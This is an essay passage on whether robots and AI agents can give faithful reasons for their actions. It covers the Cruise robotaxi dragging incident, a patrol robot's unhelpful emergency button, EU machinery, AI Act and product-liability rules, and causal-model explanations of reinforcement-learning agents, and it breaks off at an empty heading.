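People often invent reasons for their choices, so it may seem unfair to ask robots for true ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

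The experiment shows that sincere explanations can be unfaithful, not that people never act for reasons. A shopper who came in because she needed stockings could still say so truthfully. Nisbett and Wilson could correct the shoppers because the stockings were identical, which left position as a likely cause. Researchers can study a robot in the same way, without relying on any explanation it gives. If they added a program that produced fluent reasons for the robot's swerves, they would only reproduce the shoppers' mistake.

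### Reasons ascribed from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would deny that a reason has to be stored separately. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, a chess program that keeps protecting its queen wants to keep the queen, even if no part of its code represents that desire. Likewise, the walking robot could have swerved because it wanted to avoid the grass.

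People make such ascriptions easily. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by the psychologist Fritz Heider in which participants watched a film of moving geometric shapes and described the shapes' intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller also repeats an example that helps to separate better ascriptions from worse ones. Romeo would climb or knock down a wall between him and Juliet, while iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop at a wall in their way.

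By this test, an ascribed goal is useful if the system finds another way to reach the goal when the first is blocked. Some robot policies would do fairly well, since they can steer around people in arrangements they never encountered in training. The robot that avoided the grass on one side by walking into the grass on the other did less well.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a more exact test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. Even if the patient were guaranteed to die without surgery too, withholding surgery would not be just as good for the surgeon, so the surgeon did not intend the death. The definition gives sensible answers, but applying it requires knowing what counts as good for the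 agent, and a trained policy's behaviour in one environment does not determine that.

Dennett could accept that several ascriptions fit equally well and that no further fact makes one of them right. That position is coherent, and it may be enough for casually predicting what a robot will do. But someone who wants to know what would have prevented a collision has to find out what the robot's movement depended on, and an ascribed desire doesn't identify that.

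### World models in capable agents

A more technical objection is that a capable enough network must contain something like beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in a world of causally connected variables after someone has intervened on them and told the agent what changed. They prove that if the agent decides nearly optimally after every such change, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the world from its decisions. The better the decisions, the smaller the errors in the model. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

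The 2025 theorem is about new goals instead of new conditions. Richens and colleagues show how to extract a model of the world from an agent's choices between carefully chosen either-or goals. Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds with probability 0.7. We ask it either to press a red button and then succeed in at most k of ten grasps, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than k. A good agent presses the button for the likelier result. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, so it presses blue when k = 6. The probability of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses red when k = 7. We can infer from this switch alone that the success rate is about 0.7.

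For an agent that can handle goals with up to n successive parts and whose chance of success is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and a perfect agent, that is 0.065. The method also worked in a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions, even though its agents failed completely at some goals.

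The two theorems need strong assumptions:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent must handle | Interventions on all the variables in its environment | Many goals with several successive parts |
| The environment | The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its success | Finite, unchanging and fully observed, with every state reachable from every other |
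| What can be recovered | An approximate causal model | The approximate probability of each result of each action |

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

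The walking policy is far from meeting these conditions. It accepts one kind of goal, a velocity, and its training varied some physical properties within set ranges. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results need not learn a model. For policies with a single fixed reward, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information the best policy contains about its world. If every possible world is equally likely beforehand, the amount is n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, whereas a full description of the world would need 39,600 separate probabilities.

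Even if a future robot met all the conditions, its model would not amount to a reason. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. Their procedure also recovers how the world really works, which may differ from whatever the agent relied on. In Davidson's terms, the model could at most be the belief part of a primary reason. The agent would also need a want, and the belief and the want together would have to cause the action. An agent that takes goals as inputs can cite only the goal it was given. "You asked me to fetch the cup" explains why it went to the kitchen but not why it swerved on the way.

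Some learned controllers come closer to having reasons to cite because they explicitly use a model to choose actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that predict the consequences of several candidate actions and choose between them with a utility, a score for how good each result would be. Such a robot could truthfully report that it turned left because it predicted a collision straight ahead. The prediction might still be wrong about causes, since a model trained only on recordings can treat something that merely accompanies an action as an effect of it.

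## Two incidents: what bystanders and investigators wanted explained

In 2019, a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles. A bystander, Cogo Guebara, ran to the police department's patrol robot and pressed its emergency button. According to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), the robot told her to step out of the way. She kept pressing, then crouched in front of its camera in case it needed to see her face. Her companion called 911. The robot continued along its pre-programmed route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left on a stretcher.

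The button called Knightscope, the company that makes and leases the robots, instead of the police, because the police department had not yet connected the button to its own dispatchers. An engineer would not have found this out by studying the robot's navigation software. No signs in the park explained it either. The police chief said he didn't want to advertise features that weren't working yet, and a Knightscope executive said people's uncertainty about what the robot could do helped deter crime.

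### Cause, purpose and norm

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) uses this incident, which it mistakenly places on a boardwalk in Santa Clarita, to distinguish three kinds of explanation that people demand of a robot. A causal explanation answers the "how come?" question from the first section, and a purposive explanation answers the "what for?" question. A normative explanation states which rules or social norms the robot took into account.

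Suppose Guebara had asked, "Why won't you call the police?" The causal answer is that the button placed a call to somewhere other than the police and the robot's route was fixed. The purposive answer is that the robot was there to patrol, film and remind people about litter. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position might also cite its regulations, or mention that only an authorised official can redirect it. But NBC News describes no rule for weighing an emergency against a patrol, so the normative answer may be that the robot had no such rule.

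A second case from Arnold and colleagues shows why a cause and a purpose may not be enough of an explanation. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waited for a crossing light on the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get off the road. The robot's design made it wait there, and its purpose was to cross when the light allowed, but it had no concept of blocking someone's way. The designers promised to change its map, which could only help wheelchair users in the future.

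Arnold and colleagues argue that after-the-fact rationalisations meet none of the three demands. They mean methods that fit a readable account to a neural network's behaviour without showing that the account matches how the network works. Such an account can accurately describe patterns in the behaviour but be wrong about what causes them. Similarly, a purpose that an observer ascribes to a robot may predict its next move in one task but not what it would do elsewhere. If a robot says it was "just trying to help" when nothing in its controller represents helping, Arnold and colleagues call the explanation "crass and manipulative".

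Their alternative is a robot that plans from explicit rules. In a simulated shop, the robot can afford a watch or a pair of glasses, but not both. It has one rule to leave with as many objects as possible and a more important rule not to shoplift, so it buys the glasses and leaves. If someone asks why it didn't take both, it works out which plan for doing so would violate its rules least. That plan involves stealing, so the robot answers that it would have broken a more important rule. The answer is faithful because the planner chose by comparing violations of those rules. However, the method assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the robot knows its world perfectly. It also can't explain the behavior of a robot whose policy contains no such rules.

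That owner might reply that a tested approximation is good enough for many purposes. Suppose engineers place people at various distances from a delivery robot thousands of times and find that it always stops when someone is within a metre of its front. This finding is also causal, and pedestrians can rely on it even if the network contains no one-metre rule. Arnold and colleagues partly agree. They write that for some shared tasks, predicting a robot may matter more than explaining it, and that a Mars rover might not need to explain itself if its engineers understand it well.

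Their criticism is convincing for accounts that nobody has checked against the robot, but less convincing for tested accounts, at least under the conditions tested. Explanations that cite purposes or norms are harder to justify. An operator can truthfully state what a robot is for, as long as nobody presents this as the robot's own goal. Tests can show that a robot's behaviour complies with a norm, but compliance doesn't show that the norm guided it.

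### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise with nobody on board, ran over her, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and disputed some of their conclusions. The main events were as follows, with times in seconds before (−) or after the taxi first touched the pedestrian:

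| Time | On the road | In the taxi's software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane against the signal while the taxi accelerates | A pedestrian who will be out of the way in time |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but no check for a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A pedestrian, with tracking that soon becomes intermittent |
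| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Intermittent tracking |
| −0.25 | The taxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to respond | Occupied space ahead; commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off, reaching 7.7 mph | A manoeuvre called an "outermost lane stop" |
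| 5.8 | Her body is holding back a wheel | A mismatch in wheel rotation; a command to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | |

The software located collisions by looking up the objects it had been tracking with lidar just before the impact. At that moment, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. It would have chosen an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but because it had recorded a side impact, it chose to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

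Exponent calls the side-impact error the "root cause" of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. A counterfactual test doesn't support that ranking, because the taxi would have stayed where it was if the software had registered a frontal impact, and probably also if the map had been right. The ranking makes more sense as advice about what to repair, since a correct map would have helped only because the taxi happened to be in the outermost lane.

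The error that mattered in the second movement was the software's wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was. Its trouble recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference, because its collision rules treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a person.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), its engineers spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar situations to check whether the fault could recur. Cruise then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and stated that, with the updated version, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October.

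The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could intervene. Cruise's remote assistants were connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, and Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their permission to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging entirely. Waiting would have worked even if the software had made both of its mistakes, so better collision software was not the only possible remedy.

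Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all is more disputed. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake by then. An attentive person needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people. The taxi also had earlier warning, because the Nissan hit her in full view of the taxi's cameras 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. It did accept that the software's failure to anticipate her entering the lane contributed to the crash.

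### What the regulators wanted to know

In its first public account, Cruise blamed the driver of the Nissan. This correctly explained why the woman was in the taxi's path, but not why the taxi moved again after it had stopped. For some time, Cruise gave regulators little reason to ask about that second movement.

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day, the company planned to show officials the full video without mentioning the second movement, relying on them to see it for themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account, in which the video ended at the taxi's first stop and the department learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October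 on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report such crashes within a day and asks on its form for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports, and first included it in an update on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to improve its reporting by describing "the role or performance" of the driving software. It also had to report every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety.

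Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included such an intent (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision in return for deferred prosecution.

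The regulators mostly asked causal questions: what the taxi did, what part the software played and whether it could happen again. They also asked normative ones. NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were taking appropriate care around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Koopman points to a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must reduce speed. The taxi gained about 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. An investigator can establish that this conflicts with the rule without knowing whether the software contained any version of it. A regulator can therefore begin by identifying the norms a robot broke, before taking up Arnold and colleagues' question of which norms it used.

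### If one network had been driving

Exponent could trace the second movement to a particular mistake because Cruise's software passed named results from one part to the next. One of these results, "side impact", was false, and the software used it to choose the manoeuvre. That result was the taxi's discrete reason for pulling over, in the sense used in the first section.

Even this taxi had a part that was harder to explain, a deep neural network that predicted where pedestrians and vehicles would go. Exponent's published review gives some of the network's predictions, including that the pedestrian would cross the taxi's lane, but doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

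If a single network had turned the camera images directly into steering and acceleration, investigators could still have established that the taxi stopped, moved off 0.05 seconds later and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. They could still have seen her legs in the left-hand camera's recording, where they were visible throughout. But they would have had no record of a side impact, and they could not have told from the logs whether the network had got her position wrong, failed to detect her, or responded to something else in the scene.

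They would have had to experiment. They could have fed the recorded images back into the network, changed how much of her body was visible, and checked whether it still commanded the taxi to move. They could also have rebuilt the scene in a simulator and varied her position. If the taxi stayed still whenever more of her was visible, that would be a causal explanation of the dragging, though edited images can also make a network behave oddly because they look unlike anything in its training. The repair would also be harder, because Cruise could update one subsystem, whereas the maker of a single-network driver would probably have to retrain the whole network and then test whether its other behaviour had changed.

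NHTSA's crash form would be no harder to complete for such a car, because describing events before, during and after a crash requires no knowledge of how the software works. The federal recall form does have a field for the cause of a defect. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", and described the side-impact error in the field above.

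## What European law requires a robot's maker to explain

A hypothetical driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse in the European Union. Its emergency brake depends on a neural network that takes in camera images and laser scans and outputs a braking force. The maker trains the network in a simulator, freezes its weights and sells the truck in March 2027. A few months later, a worker steps out from behind a rack carrying a large cardboard box. The truck doesn't brake, and it hits her and fractures her leg.

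The maker's engineers feed the recorded images and scans back into the network, and again it outputs no braking. When they edit the box out of the recording, it brakes. They then try boxes of different sizes in the simulator and find that the network usually misses people when a box covers most of the body. They can now give a causal explanation, which is that the truck failed to brake because the box hid the worker. They can't give the network's own reason for driving on, because it has none on record. Whether anyone can demand even the causal explanation depends on who is asking and under which law.

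### What the operator must hear in advance

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the European Union. It covers warehouse trucks but excludes ordinary road vehicles, such as the taxi in the San Francisco collision.

One requirement comes close to a duty to give reasons. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its maker must, where relevant, adapt it to communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and ...", to operators in a comprehensible way.

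This requirement does little to help the injured worker, because it concerns planned actions, not accidents that have already happened. It also covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Someone who merely walks through the danger zone is an "exposed person", not an operator. The same clause does require the machine to respond "adequately and appropriately" to people in general, but this doesn't oblige it to explain its actions to them.

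Even towards operators, the duty is fairly weak. It belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. If the state of the art puts one of the regulation's objectives out of reach, the maker has to get as close to it as possible. A maker could argue that nobody can yet get a reliable "why" from a braking network.

"Going to bay 12 because you sent me there" is a faithful explanation if the truck stores its assignments and uses them to choose its route. "Slowing down because someone is ahead" is harder to justify. If a separate program displays that message whenever the brake comes on, it can be false, because the network might brake for a reflection on the floor. The maker could find out how often this happens by testing the brake with people, reflections and empty aisles, but the clause requires only that messages be comprehensible and doesn't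 mention accuracy.

### What the truck must record

The Machinery Regulation also requires self-evolving machines to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their safety software and to keep the data for a year. The data is kept only so that a national authority can check, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The clause does not give the worker, her employer or her union access to the data.

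The regulation leaves open what counts as the decision-making process of a neural network. A log entry such as "08:14:07, no braking" would record the decision but not the process. Saving every number the network computed would add little, because few of those numbers mean much by themselves and engineers can recompute them from the inputs and the weights. The most useful record would be the images and scans from the seconds before the accident, together with the version of the network that was running. With these, engineers can replay the scene and change one thing at a time. Another clause helps identify the version by requiring that a log of safety software uploaded after the sale be available for five years after each upload.

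### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The duties to communicate planned actions and to record decision data apply only to self-evolving machines, and the regulation doesn't define that term. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports "considerable debate" about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers.

On a narrow reading, a machine is self-evolving only if it keeps learning in use. This is the more natural meaning of the words, and several passages support it. Makers have to assess hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and the rules for control systems mention a "learning phase". A recital, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's aims, describes advanced machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. A frozen network doesn't learn in use, so it will always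 output the same braking force when given the same images.

An outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches" before they are sold. The argument for a broad reading, which includes networks frozen after training, is based on the regulation's purpose. Products are put in this category partly because engineers may be uncertain how to assess the risks of a new technology, and they face that uncertainty with frozen networks too. A narrow reading, which includes only components that keep learning in use, would also leave the category nearly empty. Makers must prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules wherever the changes could be hazardous, so few would risk selling an emergency brake that kept learning.

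The text alone doesn't settle which reading is right, because the wording supports the narrow one and the purpose supports the broad one. Under the narrow reading, the maker can sell the truck without a display of planned actions or a record of decision data. It still has to ensure that errors in the control system's logic don't create hazardous situations, because that requirement applies to every machine.

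### The AI Act and the exception for machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that stop learning before they go on sale, and it sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These must log events automatically, and the maker must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The instructions must help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output, and must describe known circumstances that could endanger people. The engineers' finding about boxes would have belonged in the instructions if they had made it before the sale.

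After a serious accident, the maker of a high-risk AI system has to investigate and report to the authorities. The report is due as soon as the maker establishes a causal link between the system and the accident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days. Establishing this link is less demanding than the engineers' task of explaining the failure. If a robot's brake failed and someone was injured as a result, the maker has to report that the failure led to the injury even if it doesn't yet know why the brake failed.

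None of these rules will apply directly to the truck. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation now becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's safeguards, including logging, transparency and the reporting of serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

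Lawmakers said the transfer would simplify the rules for a sector that has its own needs and where two laws might overlap. The brake's maker, for example, could have faced one logging duty under the Machinery Regulation, with data kept for a year, and another under the AI Act, with data kept for at least six months.

Technical standards, which describe in detail how to meet a legal requirement, were also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. This delay is a good reason to postpone the rules, but it has little bearing on which law should contain them.

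Trade unions objected to the transfer. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague, and the driver has to brake instead. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because no record exists. They complain that workers and manufacturers don't know how completely the Commission will carry over the safeguards. Until it does, makers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani reply that "standards cannot replace the law". They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. A recital in the Digital Omnibus supports this, describing the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them".

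The delay probably harms warehouse workers less than the unions suggest. The high-risk rules had never applied to machinery, and makers of lifts and toys that contain AI don't have to meet them until August 2028 either. The Commission's choice of which rules to carry over matters more, because its list doesn't include the AI Act's duty on employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

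The new requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and the AI Act generally classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It is still unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the truck's brake might be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new requirements.

The Commission also doesn't have to carry over Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation, though this right would hardly have helped the injured worker. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using certain listed systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant rejected by the warehouse because of a software score could use this right. But emergency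 brakes aren't on the list, and nobody at the warehouse decided that the truck should keep going.

### What the injured worker can obtain in court

The worker's best chance of learning what happened is to sue the maker. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left out products first sold on that very day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

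She has to prove that the truck was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is mainly a question about how the truck behaved, and a court can often answer it without knowing how the network arrived at its output.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the maker has to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the EU, the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has.

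That would plausibly give her the recording of the accident, the results of earlier tests and a list of similar failures. It probably wouldn't require the maker to run new experiments. If the engineers hadn't already replayed the scene without the box, she might need her own expert, with access to the network, to do it.

The recording may no longer exist by then. She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the decision data to be kept for only one year, and only if the truck is self-evolving. The regulation also allows the data to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies, so the maker might contest her right to see it.

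She may be able to win without any explanation. The court must presume that the truck was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence it owes her, if the truck did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction, and a truck driving into someone in a well-lit aisle might also qualify. The recitals also treat the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach of a safety requirement, so the meaning of "self-evolving" could decide whether the maker begins the trial at a disadvantage.

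If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what she can't prove is at least likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, along with cases in which a claimant would have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make the causal link harder to prove.

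The maker can rebut all these presumptions, and a causal explanation might help. Suppose a replay showed that the truck would have braked if another employee hadn't taped over its camera. The maker could argue that the truck was safe when sold. It might still lose, because a court could expect a safe truck to stop when its camera is covered. If the truck was defective, the other employee's part in the accident wouldn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured worker. The finding about the box would instead hurt the maker's case, since people in warehouses carry boxes all day.

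The maker can't escape liability just because nobody understands the network. It has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict or exclude that defence. But discovering a defect is easier than explaining it, and a few trials with people carrying boxes would have revealed this one.

### When a counterfactual is enough

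Data protection law contains a stronger right to an explanation, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice described what would satisfy it. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

In case C-203/22, the Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so the explanation must be faithful to the process that was used.

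The Court also ruled that handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It did not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. For a credit profile, it suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU press release on the case, repeats the suggestion. This kind of explanation is a counterfactual, like the engineers' finding that the truck would have braked if the worker hadn't been carrying the box.

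The injured worker probably couldn't rely on the ruling, though. It concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The explanation covers how the process used someone's personal data. A broken leg is certainly significant, and the truck's images might count as personal data if they identify her. But the Court described the main purpose of the explanation as enabling people to give their point of view and contest the decision, which makes little sense for a braking decision that had to be made within a second.

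A robot's recordings could also lead to such a decision. If the warehouse used software that automatically cut the shifts of workers who often got in the truck's way, those workers could ask how the software had used their data.

### Who can ask, and for what

| Who may ask | What the law provides | Would a causal explanation be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truck's operator | What the truck is going to do and why, where relevant and if the truck is self-evolving (Machinery Regulation) | Probably, if the maker has tested it and the truck gives it in advance |
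| A national authority | A year of decision data if the truck is self-evolving, and a five-year log of software versions (Machinery Regulation) | No. The authority can demand the records themselves, which engineers can use to find causes |
| The warehouse company | By August 2028, requirements reflecting the AI Act's rules on instructions and known risks, if the brake is high-risk | Partly. Findings such as the one about boxes would help it to use the truck safely |
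| The injured worker, through a court | Relevant evidence that the maker already has (Directive 2024/2853) | She has a right to evidence, not an explanation, but the maker can use an explanation to contest a presumption |
| A person affected by a deployer's decision, such as a rejected job applicant | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Partly. The deployer must also describe how it used the system |
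| A person subject to a significant, fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data (data protection law) | Often, if it also makes clear which data the process used |

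## Explaining with a small causal graph: a strategy-game agent and a block-stacking robot

The engineers who investigated the warehouse truck had to think of the cardboard box before they could test whether it mattered. A causal graph prepared in advance could make such explanations more routine. Researchers choose a few named variables, work out which affect which, and write a program that answers questions by following the graph's arrows. One group has done this for an agent that plays a strategy game, and another for robot arms that stack cubes. Both groups learned the numbers in their models from simulated experience. Their programs give clear answers about the effects of actions, but neither analyzes how the controller chose those actions.

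### Why the agent built a supply depot

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases, train soldiers and try to destroy one another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains the choices of an agent that learned to play a simplified version by trial and error. The agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers and attack.

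The *action influence model* is a structural causal model in which every arrow is tied to an action. A person draws the graph, which has nine variables for the strategy game. An arrow runs from the number of workers to the number of supply depots, and it applies only when the agent builds a depot. Arrows from the depots and the barracks to the number of soldiers apply only when the agent trains soldiers. When the agent attacks, the number of soldiers affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys, and destroying them earns the reward.

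The person supplies only the arrows. During training, a program stores what the agent did and how the variables changed, then fits an equation for each variable and each action that affects it. For training soldiers, the equation has the form

soldiers = f(supply depots, barracks)

where f can be as simple as a weighted sum. A stored step in which the agent trained soldiers updates this equation and leaves the equations for other actions alone.

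If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots lead to more soldiers, who destroy more of the enemy. A long chain could overwhelm the listener, so the program reports only the action's immediate effect and the variables that earn the reward.

A "why not" question takes more work. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. It builds another depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program uses the model to work out when a barracks would have been the best choice, which is when the agent has 3 depots and everything else is the same. It then compares the two cases, keeps only what differs and adds the goal. Its answer is that building a supply depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy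 more units and buildings. This answer leaves out the most informative part, the comparison between 1 depot and 3.

The program never queries the policy, and nobody gives the network a state with three depots to check whether it would build a barracks. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges that these answers explain why the action "would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it". In Davidson's terms, the answers give a reason for the action without showing that it was the agent's reason.

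### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict what an agent would do next. The program calculates how much each action would change the variables it affects, and guesses that the agent will take the action with the largest effect. The follow-up replaces this guess with a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, which a program trains to copy the agent's recorded choices. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, using whichever of three kinds of equation did best on each task:

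| Task | Variables | Actions | Action influence model | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Collect and deliver a taxi passenger | 4 | 6 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Land a spacecraft | 8 | 4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Walk on two legs | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| Play simplified StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 97.4 |

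The walking task most resembles controlling a robot, and both methods did worst on it. Its actions are continuous quantities instead of choices from a short list, and Madumal and colleagues write that their model can't handle continuous actions accurately. The four-legged robot in the first section, with its twelve joint angles, would pose the same problem. Madumal and colleagues also point out that simple equations were enough for StarCraft II partly because they assumed linear relationships among only nine variables.

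The 94.7 per cent accuracy shows that the agent usually does what the model rates as most useful, but not that the model describes how the agent decides. The decision tree at least imitates the agent's choices. The follow-up uses the tree to select which variables to mention, and discards any that are not on the causal chain from the action to the reward. However, the tree's tests may not be the ones that mattered inside the network.

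### What the explanations did for people

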